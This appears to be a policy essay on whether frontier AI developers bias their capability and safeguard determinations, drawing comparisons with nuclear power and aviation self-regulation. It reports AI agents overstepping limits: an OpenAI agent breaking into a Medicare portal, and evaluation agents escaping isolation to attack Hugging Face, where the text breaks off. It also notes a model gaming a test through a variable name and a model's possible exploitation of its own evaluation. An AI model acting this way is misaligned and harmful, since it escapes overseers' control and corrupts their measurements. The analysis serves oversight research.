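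As a useful check, we can look at industries chosen for their success. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, studied nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation because all four have well-developed ways of managing risk. They found that governments commonly define how much risk is acceptable, firms must show that they meet the standard, and outsiders inspect them repeatedly. In the United States, for example, nuclear operators must show that the risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The paper described AI developers as mostly governing themselves. The European Commission has since gained its current powers over them, but most of the contrast remains. Nuclear power and aviation appear among both the failures and the successes, so the arrangements for managing risk at a particular time seem to matter more than the industry.

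The conditions also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes the bias. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and the table has only eight rows. Studies of single industries help because they can examine one condition at a time, as the Chilean study did with competition. Nobody has isolated the effect of rare disasters in this way, because disasters too rare for a firm to learn much from also give researchers little data. That part of the argument relies on calculating how slowly evidence accumulates.

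Two findings suggest that the conditions reinforce each other. In New York, competition made car testing more lenient, especially for cars whose tests were easier to rig. American banks short of capital lowered their risk estimates less for borrowers whom outsiders could check. Both findings are consistent with firms weighing the gain against the chance of detection. Neither study involved a catastrophe, and neither shows how all four conditions combine.

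Another objection is that AI developers gain from exaggerating their models' power. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, signalled that he saw recent warnings about AI as a coordinated campaign. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Both have commercial interests in the matter, but they have a point. A frightening model attracts attention and investment, and strict rules can keep out smaller rivals.

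However, a developer can get most of these benefits by calling its model the most powerful yet, or by warning about AI in general, without finding that the model has crossed a threshold. Such a finding may bring expensive safeguards and delay. A developer that already has the safeguards in place can have less reason to avoid that finding, which may explain some precautionary classifications. This objection therefore weakens the expectation that developers will understate capabilities, but it has little effect on the expectation that they will overstate their safeguards, because hardly any customer wants a dangerous model with poor safeguards.

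Finally, many people who work on frontier AI are afraid of it, unlike garage mechanics, who have little fear of smog. CNA quotes Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who believes that AI "has the potential to kill us all". Such fear should raise risk estimates, and it may already have influenced decisions. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI point to their own pauses in testing and releasing models that did not meet safety standards.

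Staff fear is probably the most important difference between AI developers and the other firms, but its effect depends on how much power frightened staff have over decisions. NASA's working engineers thought the Shuttle was about a thousand times as dangerous as its managers did, and the launches continued. The most worried people may also leave. If ten assessors put a risk at 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, their average is 5.5%. If the two most worried resign, the average falls to 4.5%, though nobody has changed their mind. Those who stay may believe their company is safer than its rivals, and then fear of AI becomes a reason to keep ahead.

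### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident had no detectable effect on public health, but it frightened people and threatened the future of every company with a reactor. By December, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts from one company to inspect another's plants. INPO gives each plant a confidential grade from 1 to 4 and shares the lessons with the rest of the industry.

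Every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member of INPO (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

No American power reactor has melted down since, but American plants have run for only about 4,500 reactor-years in that time. If the true rate were one meltdown in 2,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing none. The record is encouraging, but it can't show how far the risk fell.

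More frequent events are better evidence. Camacho describes 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so better safety also saved the plants money. The regulator tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvements were not all due to INPO.

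Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither the regulator nor INPO's reviewers had caught the damage in the years it took to develop.

INPO improved outside measurement, although meltdowns remained rare and reactors remained complex. It gave competent people regular access to every plant and measured things that happen often enough to show a trend. It also worked because companies had a stake in one another's safety, because a second accident could have turned the public against all of them. American law added a financial reason. As Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI, after a major accident every licensed operator has to help pay the costs beyond the owner's private insurance.

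Competition among the utilities was weak as well. Most were regional monopolies in 1979, so they were unlikely to lose customers or trade secrets by letting in an inspector from another company. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that industry consortia have been key to better safety in nuclear power and aviation, and offer lessons for AI. The weak competition among utilities is a reason to be careful in applying the lessons from nuclear power.

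### Whether AI developers could copy INPO

AI developers already bear some consequences of one another's failures. After an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia announced plans for safety rules that would apply to every frontier AI company operating there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). But no scheme requires Google or Anthropic to help pay for a catastrophe at OpenAI, and each could still gain customers if a smaller accident damaged only OpenAI's reputation.

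David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, thinks embedded evaluators do a similar job to INPO's reviewers but lack the necessary independence (*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He also argues that self-regulation needs all the big firms to join and a government that can credibly threaten something stricter, and he doubts that the American government can make that threat. Developers would be reluctant to lend their best engineers to a rival, though Victor believes there are enough concerned experts to staff a separate organisation.

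The leading companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning such an organisation. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reports that they hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays further reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has said how the body would enforce them. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the necessary executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

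They modelled the plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. But most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. INPO also works alongside a regulator that can shut down a nuclear plant. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered an equivalent of INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

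Voluntary membership may also fail when newcomers arrive. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. An industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape because they have never experienced its benefits. An AI standards body would face this problem from the start, since many developers, including the Chinese ones, are not helping to plan it.

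The White House accord puts a little more pressure on companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord is still voluntary.

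### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia during its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The FAA then set up a system for reporting near misses. NASA has run it since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them.

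CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by the pilot Gabriel Accascina, describes how NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots works. Accascina once entered restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction and he thought he had been cleared to enter. He reported the mistake to NASA, which protected his identity. Because he filed promptly, he received limited immunity for the unintentional violation. NASA keeps individual reports confidential but publishes the lessons and a database that every pilot can read.

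A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake might have a 5% chance of being noticed and face a penalty of 100 if that happens. The expected penalty for staying silent is then 5. If reporting the mistake lowers that to 1, the pilot is better off reporting it, and other pilots can learn from a mistake that would usually have gone unnoticed. But if the chance of being noticed were only 0.5%, the expected penalty for silence would be 0.5, and the pilot would have no selfish reason to report.

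Immunity is therefore more attractive when outsiders have a fair chance of finding the problem anyway. A commenter on Accascina's article points out that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake, while the public learned of the recent AI breaches only when the companies chose to disclose them. AI developers may disclose little through confidential reporting until outside measurement improves.

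It also reveals only what the people who file reports can see. Airline pilots could not have warned NASA about a simulator result that Boeing had never shared with them. Similarly, many AI near misses happen inside a developer, where only its staff would notice them.

Several proposals would give AI something similar. In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account. Google took seven to eight weeks to disclose its breaches, so these deadlines would be a large improvement if developers joined and met them.

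Accascina supports the idea but notes that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run it, and governments could only observe. He objects that a company whose system failed should not alone decide whether the lessons are safe to publish. SAFE also relies on reports from organisations, whereas a pilot can contact NASA without an airline's permission. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, which lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system. At its launch in July, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. California law protects some developers' employees from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger, but gives them no neutral body like NASA to confide in.

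Governments have begun to consider incident-reporting schemes. In October, Singapore's prime minister proposed a small international pilot for sharing AI incidents and near misses, citing aviation as a model, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Australia plans to make developers report incidents quickly or face significant penalties. A government can also combine compulsory reports of serious incidents with a voluntary channel for near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses the role of each.

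Australia's official review of the Medicare breach recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the review also recommended considering new criminal offences, including one for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models. Piper Alderman, an Australian law firm, notes that the government's announcement did not address limits on how officials could use the information in an incident report. Without such limits, a developer's lawyers might advise staff to write down as little as possible about a near miss.

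## Capability determinations: what the comparison predicts and what the record shows

If AI developers share the bias that researchers found at banks and rating agencies, it should appear in their capability determinations, which are decisions about whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The comparison also suggests when the bias should appear.

Suppose a team estimates a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. In the earlier example, where safeguards cost 1, they are worth having for the developer only if that chance is above 10%. The developer therefore has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't reached the capability threshold. If it has already built most of the safeguards for another model, and extending them costs only 0.2, its cut-off falls to 2%, and the same 5% estimate is enough for it to declare that the model has crossed the capability threshold.

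A developer can also avoid an unwelcome finding by changing the test or the threshold as its models get close to crossing it. Once models score near the top of every test, the tests can no longer rule an ability out. The developer then has to declare that the model has crossed the threshold or find other grounds for saying it hasn't, and those are easier to find in expert judgment than in a score.

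| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Developers read borderline results as "not reached" when crossing is costly | A developer declares a costly crossing on evidence it could have disputed |
| Developers declare crossings when the required safeguards are ready or cheap | A developer reports a possible crossing before its safeguards are ready, and stops work because of it |
| Developers rewrite thresholds or tests as models approach them | The rewriting makes a crossing easier to find, or happens when models are nowhere near the threshold |
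| Judgment replaces measurement as tests saturate | Developers bring in harder tests with thresholds fixed in advance |

An unbiased developer could also produce all four patterns. It would prepare safeguards for a crossing it expected and replace tests that no longer distinguished between models. The most useful cases are therefore those where a developer could have defended either answer.

### Seven weeks from "not High" to "High"

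OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about two similar programming models within seven weeks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published on 18 December, found that GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion about GPT-5-Codex in September and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

OpenAI relied on three tests to decide whether GPT-5.2-Codex warranted a High rating. One consists of puzzles from professional hacking contests. Another, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model can find and exploit flaws in real web applications. The third, the cyber range, requires the model to carry out whole attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.2-Codex failed on consistency, which matters because even occasional mistakes can expose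 an attacker who works at scale.

On 5 February, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the company's first High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI assigned the rating as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three tests.

Scores on two of the tests changed little. The new model matched the old one on the contest puzzles and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for its predecessor. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

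The cyber range showed a larger improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. Four of the scenarios were new, but the newer model also led on the 11 older ones, ten to eight. Results from Irregular, the outside security tester, were mixed. The newer model was better at simulated network attacks (86% against 68%), about equal at evading detection, and slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Neither model solved any of Irregular's longer attack scenarios.

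A sceptic could argue that OpenAI used the consistency requirement to keep its models below the threshold until it was ready for them to cross it. In December, its scheme for giving vetted security workers fuller access was still a pilot. OpenAI launched the full scheme with GPT-5.3-Codex, along with other safeguards that had taken months to build. By then the High rating probably placed little burden on OpenAI, which forecast on its *Cyber Safety* page that the new measures would affect only a very small portion of traffic.

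But OpenAI had also said in December that it expected models to cross the threshold soon, and a careful company would have spent the following weeks preparing. It could also have defended another "not reached" in February, given the small change on two tests, Irregular's results and its own rule that passing all three was not sufficient. It chose the more cautious answer. (Its chief executive went further than the evidence did. According to Fortune (2026), Altman wrote that the model "hits" High.)

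The timing fits the prediction that developers declare a capability threshold crossed when their safeguards are ready, but it fits honest preparation equally well. The date OpenAI set its CVE-Bench threshold would be better evidence, because if OpenAI set it before testing either model, the narrow gap was a coincidence.

### A Critical rating that OpenAI could have disputed

OpenAI's handling of Astra is harder to explain as self-interest. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

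OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that company experts gave Astra a goal and the target's source code, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the version of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

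Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thought this score might be inflated because the model remembered some of the flaws from training.

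OpenAI could have argued that Astra had not reached the Critical threshold. One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" systems, and Irregular's result raised doubts about whether the "hardened" criterion was met. In July, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical because it could not complete an attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI still declared Astra Critical, although the rating was expensive. This is the clearest case against the prediction that developers read borderline results in their own favour.

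The timing is more ambiguous. OpenAI announced its first, tentative finding on 7 August, before its safeguards were ready, and paused some of its own work. If developers reported crossings only when convenient, OpenAI would have waited until September.

The firm finding came at a convenient time for OpenAI. On 28 August, the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached Critical, in the same post in which it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September. Had OpenAI made the firm finding on 7 August, its own rule would have required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Because it said only that it could not rule out Critical, it could decide for itself which work to pause.

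However, the August announcement had already triggered most of the burdensome measures, so OpenAI seems to have gained little by waiting for the firmer wording. It also ran more tests while it waited. The rating had some publicity value, but it also had lasting drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

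### Anthropic's upper biological threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that a successor, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2. It released Fable 5.1, the related model for general use, with the same biological safeguards as before.

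Anthropic read these borderline results as "not reached", as the comparison predicts. The CB-2 wording also gives the company a lot of discretion, because a model can help experts a great deal without replacing any of them, and no test score determines when help becomes replacement.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy defined the upper threshold for such weapons differently, as a model that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Under that definition, the June statement about well-resourced attackers would have come close to describing a crossing. The threshold therefore seems to have become harder to reach as models approached it. But "substantially uplift" was imprecise, and the newer definition identifies a specific obstacle to developing new weapons, which biologists can at least debate.

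Anthropic also volunteered that the judgment had become much less clear and described how dangerous the model would be without protection, which a company trying to hide a crossing would be unlikely to do. The February rewrite of its policy may have made such candour easier, because a finding now automatically brings fewer burdens. But if those burdens had been the main obstacle to declaring CB-2, one might have expected Anthropic to declare a crossing soon after the rewrite. It declared none for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, which suggests either that the models fall short of the threshold or that a finding is still burdensome.

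In between, Anthropic assessed another model, Claude Opus 5, largely by comparing it with Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, noted that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. In a commentary on that document, Mowshowitz accepted that if one model is below a threshold, a model that is no stronger should be below it too. That is a reasonable way to save work, but any mistake in the earlier finding carries over to the later one. If there is a 20% chance that Anthropic wrongly cleared Fable 5, clearing Opus 5 because it is no stronger does not reduce that chance.

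### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic also assesses whether its models could greatly speed up AI research, which might let AI systems improve faster than people could control. It has found no sustained doubling of the speed of AI research. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and that the model's abilities were improving along the expected trend. METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

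Yet Anthropic's own index of research automation has risen quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to rate the work. The index is therefore a self-assessment, made with systems related to the ones being rated.

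The two findings can both be true. If Claude leads 26% of the work, measured by the time people would have needed for it, and does that part instantly, research becomes 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, well short of double. But Claude also helps with the work that people lead. If it makes the remaining 74% go 1.5 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.74 ÷ 1.5 = 0.49 of what it was, and research speed doubles. The index therefore doesn't show whether research speed has doubled, because that depends on how much Claude speeds up the work people lead, which is difficult to measure.

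Anthropic has some reason to keep that estimate low, because a finding of doubled speed would alarm regulators and might require stronger protections, whereas a high figure for research that Claude leads can impress investors. Still, writing code faster may not speed up research much if experiments take weeks or computing power is scarce. A model can also be much worse than a good researcher and still lead the easiest quarter of the work. The best evidence would be a record of research results over time, such as how quickly Anthropic reduces the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, with an explanation of how much of the change came from AI.

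Capability determinations already depend heavily on judgment, as Anthropic acknowledged when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Under time pressure, the company had used the model to help debug the software used to evaluate it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit such a role. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making these decisions was breaking down. In July, he wrote that the autonomy tests for Opus 5 were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

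Anthropic's capability determinations have shifted from measurement to judgment, and the company doesn't deny it. It is less certain whether the shift has favoured Anthropic. In April, the company's judgment led it to be more cautious than its policy required. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public, partly because it doubted its own ability to evaluate a model that strong.

### Which tests OpenAI retired

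OpenAI changed many of its tests for Astra. In biology, the changes were nearly the reverse of what one would expect if it wanted to avoid unwelcome findings. That motive would favor dropping the tests that Astra was about to pass and keeping those that it was failing badly.

The table covers OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, which concerns help with new pathogens or with a complete weapons project. Where OpenAI tested more than one version of Astra, the table gives the best score.

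| Test | Status | Astra's score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how well altered virus shells package DNA | Kept | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how mutations affect a human protein | New | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | New | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict how a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve (lower is better) | New | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Pick out the protein that binds to a target | Retired | 0% | 30% |
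| Design DNA that binds to a protein better than a simple program does | Retired | 11.27% | 90% |

The retired tests were the two that Astra was furthest from passing, so keeping them would have been convenient for OpenAI. The company had technical reasons for dropping them. In the protein test, some versions of the model had used a variable's name to work out how many correct answers to expect. The DNA test compared answers with another program's predictions instead of laboratory results. OpenAI says it was developing replacements before it began testing Astra.

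The new thresholds are less reassuring because OpenAI based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, admitted that setting them was difficult, and expects to change them. The changes so far don't strongly support the prediction about rewritten tests, but it will look much stronger if a later model scores 0.62 on the virus-shell test and OpenAI then moves the threshold to 0.70.

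OpenAI made another choice against its own interest when it tested Astra for the High level. Astra refused to answer many questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, so it scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. Astra then exceeded the thresholds on three of the four High tests, and OpenAI kept it at High as a precaution. Keeping it there added little burden, because OpenAI had been applying the High biological safeguards to its models for some time. But the treatment of refusals shows that the company sometimes uses its discretion to raise a score.

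The tests for AI self-improvement give more cause for doubt. OpenAI's High threshold in this category is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer, and the company found that all of these models, including Astra, fell below it. In December, it based that finding on four tests. By September, it had revised one, dropped the other three and added four new ones. It explained that one of its older measures was becoming saturated and that another contained problems no model could have solved under the test conditions.

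Both reasons are good. The new tests are also harder and closer to real research, as an honest assessor would want. In one, Astra found the cause of about 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, and OpenAI judged this below the level that would indicate High capability. But because most of the tests are new, outsiders cannot follow one measure over time to see how close the models are getting to High capability. A longer record on the same tests, with thresholds published before the results, would make this finding much easier to trust.

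### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other developers give outsiders less to test. For Google DeepMind, the best evidence is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The paper compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Reed and McCaslin also helped write STREAM.

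Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, but not with people, and showed that it was somewhat better than they were. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Leaving out the human scores made the model look less alarming, but that may have been an oversight, since Google DeepMind reported margins of error on a virology test that the other two developers left out. Good multiple-choice scores also do not establish that a model can help someone in a laboratory.

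OpenAI's report on o3 had a similar weakness. It used an easier version of the virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so there appeared to be no progress. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio, which made the test, published its recommendation only after the report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

For the best-documented test in each report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the standard's 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. None of the three stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities. Without such a statement, a developer can explain away almost any score afterwards. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance examples of results that would point to a higher risk, without committing to act on those results automatically.

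The comparison covers three reports from spring 2025, which the researchers chose because they were among the most detailed available. The researchers also thought reporting had improved over time. OpenAI's report on Astra, which gives numerical thresholds for each biological test, is an example.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a rival's release can keep Meta's model below the critical threshold, so it is hard to say what would count as a borderline result. This approach is convenient for Meta, which has released powerful models that anyone can download and that it could not recall. It is also a defensible attempt to measure what difference a model makes. To test for bias, an outsider would need Meta's estimate of the danger before it took other companies' models into account.

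In xAI's August 2025 framework, the main limit for biological weapons was on how often a model answers forbidden questions, which had to be less than one time in 20, rather than on how much the model knows. Such a rule lets a company largely avoid deciding whether its model is dangerous, which could be generously interpreted as skipping an uncertain judgment to go straight to protection. But a 5% answer rate poses much less risk in a weak model than in one that could replace an expert, so the company still has to assess capability to know whether the limit is strict enough.

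### Frameworks too vague to break

Many of these disputes arise because the frameworks don't specify what would count as a crossing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

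No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Frameworks typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions. They described major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders struggled to tell these changes from sensible updates because companies did not explain them in a log.

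To see what was already feasible, the researchers combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 28% |

Immature science is a good explanation for the last row. Even a company that copied everyone's best ideas on analysing risk would score only 28%, so perhaps nobody knows how to do much better. But it is a poor explanation for the first row, because companies in other industries have had internal auditors and senior risk officers for decades, and adopting them requires no scientific advance. Seven of the 12 AI companies still scored zero on internal audit.

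Vague commitments also give developers a legal advantage. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to act when a model scores 70% on a named test, it is easy to tell whether it has broken that promise, but this is almost never clear if it promises to act on "meaningful" risk. A vague rule also lets a cautious company act early, however, as OpenAI did with Astra.

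Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, not what they did, and gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality, so low scores are not evidence that a company's findings are biased. They work for SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger risk management. Their results mainly explain why bias would be hard to detect, because when a framework doesn't fix the threshold in advance, "reached" and "not reached" can both be consistent with it.

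### A trial that found no significant help

The strongest evidence that developers may err towards caution comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. About half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

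Developers had already classed some models from that period as dangerous. Anthropic, for example, applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. Developers that always leaned towards denying danger would not be expected to restrict models that then failed to help novices measurably. Their tests, mostly written questions about laboratory work, seem to have overstated how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

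The trial is less conclusive about whether the models were harmless. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. If AI had doubled the chance of success from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

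The models probably helped a little, and the trial's results don't rule out that they helped a lot. For a weapon that could kill thousands, even a modest improvement might justify safeguards. A developer that classifies a model as a precaution is claiming only that it cannot rule out the ability. The trial's results came out in February 2026, too late for a developer deciding in the spring of 2025. To show that the developer had been too cautious, a critic would have to show that the evidence available then ruled out the ability, or that the safeguards were more burdensome than the remaining risk warranted.

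The trial also does not bear on the more recent decisions. It tested novices, while Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level in biology concern experts and new weapons, and the models of 2026 are much more capable. A cautious finding about biology in 2025, when the safeguards were already built or nearly so, is also not evidence of how a developer would treat a finding that might stop its research.

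OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its High rating for Astra in biology. Lowering the rating would be reasonable after a large trial in which people with Astra's full help did no better than people without it. A developer that lowered a rating after a small trial like this one, but required much stronger evidence to raise one, would be checking only the results it disliked.

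## Safeguard determinations: what the comparison predicts and what the record shows

A developer that finds a model dangerous must then judge whether its safeguards are good enough, and it has more discretion in this judgment than in the first. A capability threshold at least describes something a model can or cannot do. OpenAI's standard for safeguards is only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

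A safeguard determination that was right when the developer made it can also become wrong, because attackers keep trying new approaches and share the ones that work. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts to get forbidden help will almost certainly stop someone who tries once, but someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer can therefore justify rating the same filter excellent or poor, depending on which attacker it considers.

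Developers usually combine several safeguards, which adds the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and do fail independently, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if there is a 5% chance that one shared flaw disables all three, an attack's chance of getting through rises to about 5%, or 50 times as high. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal that they share a flaw.

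A failure may also go undetected. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model has no reason to report it, and if the monitoring failed, the developer's records will not show the failure.

### Three predictions

If developers lean towards convenient answers, they should tend to find their safeguards sufficient by the planned release date. They could do this honestly, by testing the safeguards, repairing whatever failed and testing again. If inadequate safeguards have a 20% chance of passing a given round by luck, they have a 67% chance of passing at least one round in five. Delayed and cancelled releases would be evidence against this prediction. Releases that go ahead are only weak evidence for it, because a developer that follows its framework releases only models whose safeguards it has approved.

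The comparison also predicts that developers will loosen their requirements when those requirements are about to stop work. A strict rule doesn't hold up any work until a model triggers it, and the company that would then have to stop can rewrite the rule instead. It would be evidence against this prediction if a developer followed a rule that held up its work, even though it could have reinterpreted it.

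Finally, outsiders or live incidents should reveal failures before the developer's own assessment does. If a developer's tests have a 5% chance of finding a given flaw each month, and attackers, outside researchers and escaped agents together have a 15% chance, the developer will find it first only about one time in four. An honest developer with too few testers would show the same pattern. The public record probably exaggerates this pattern, since outsiders don't hear about most of the flaws that a developer finds and fixes itself.

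### How OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with an evaluation called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, so it relied heavily on isolation. The agents should have had no internet access and no contact with one another. But hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold material relevant to their tasks. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

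| Date | Event | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
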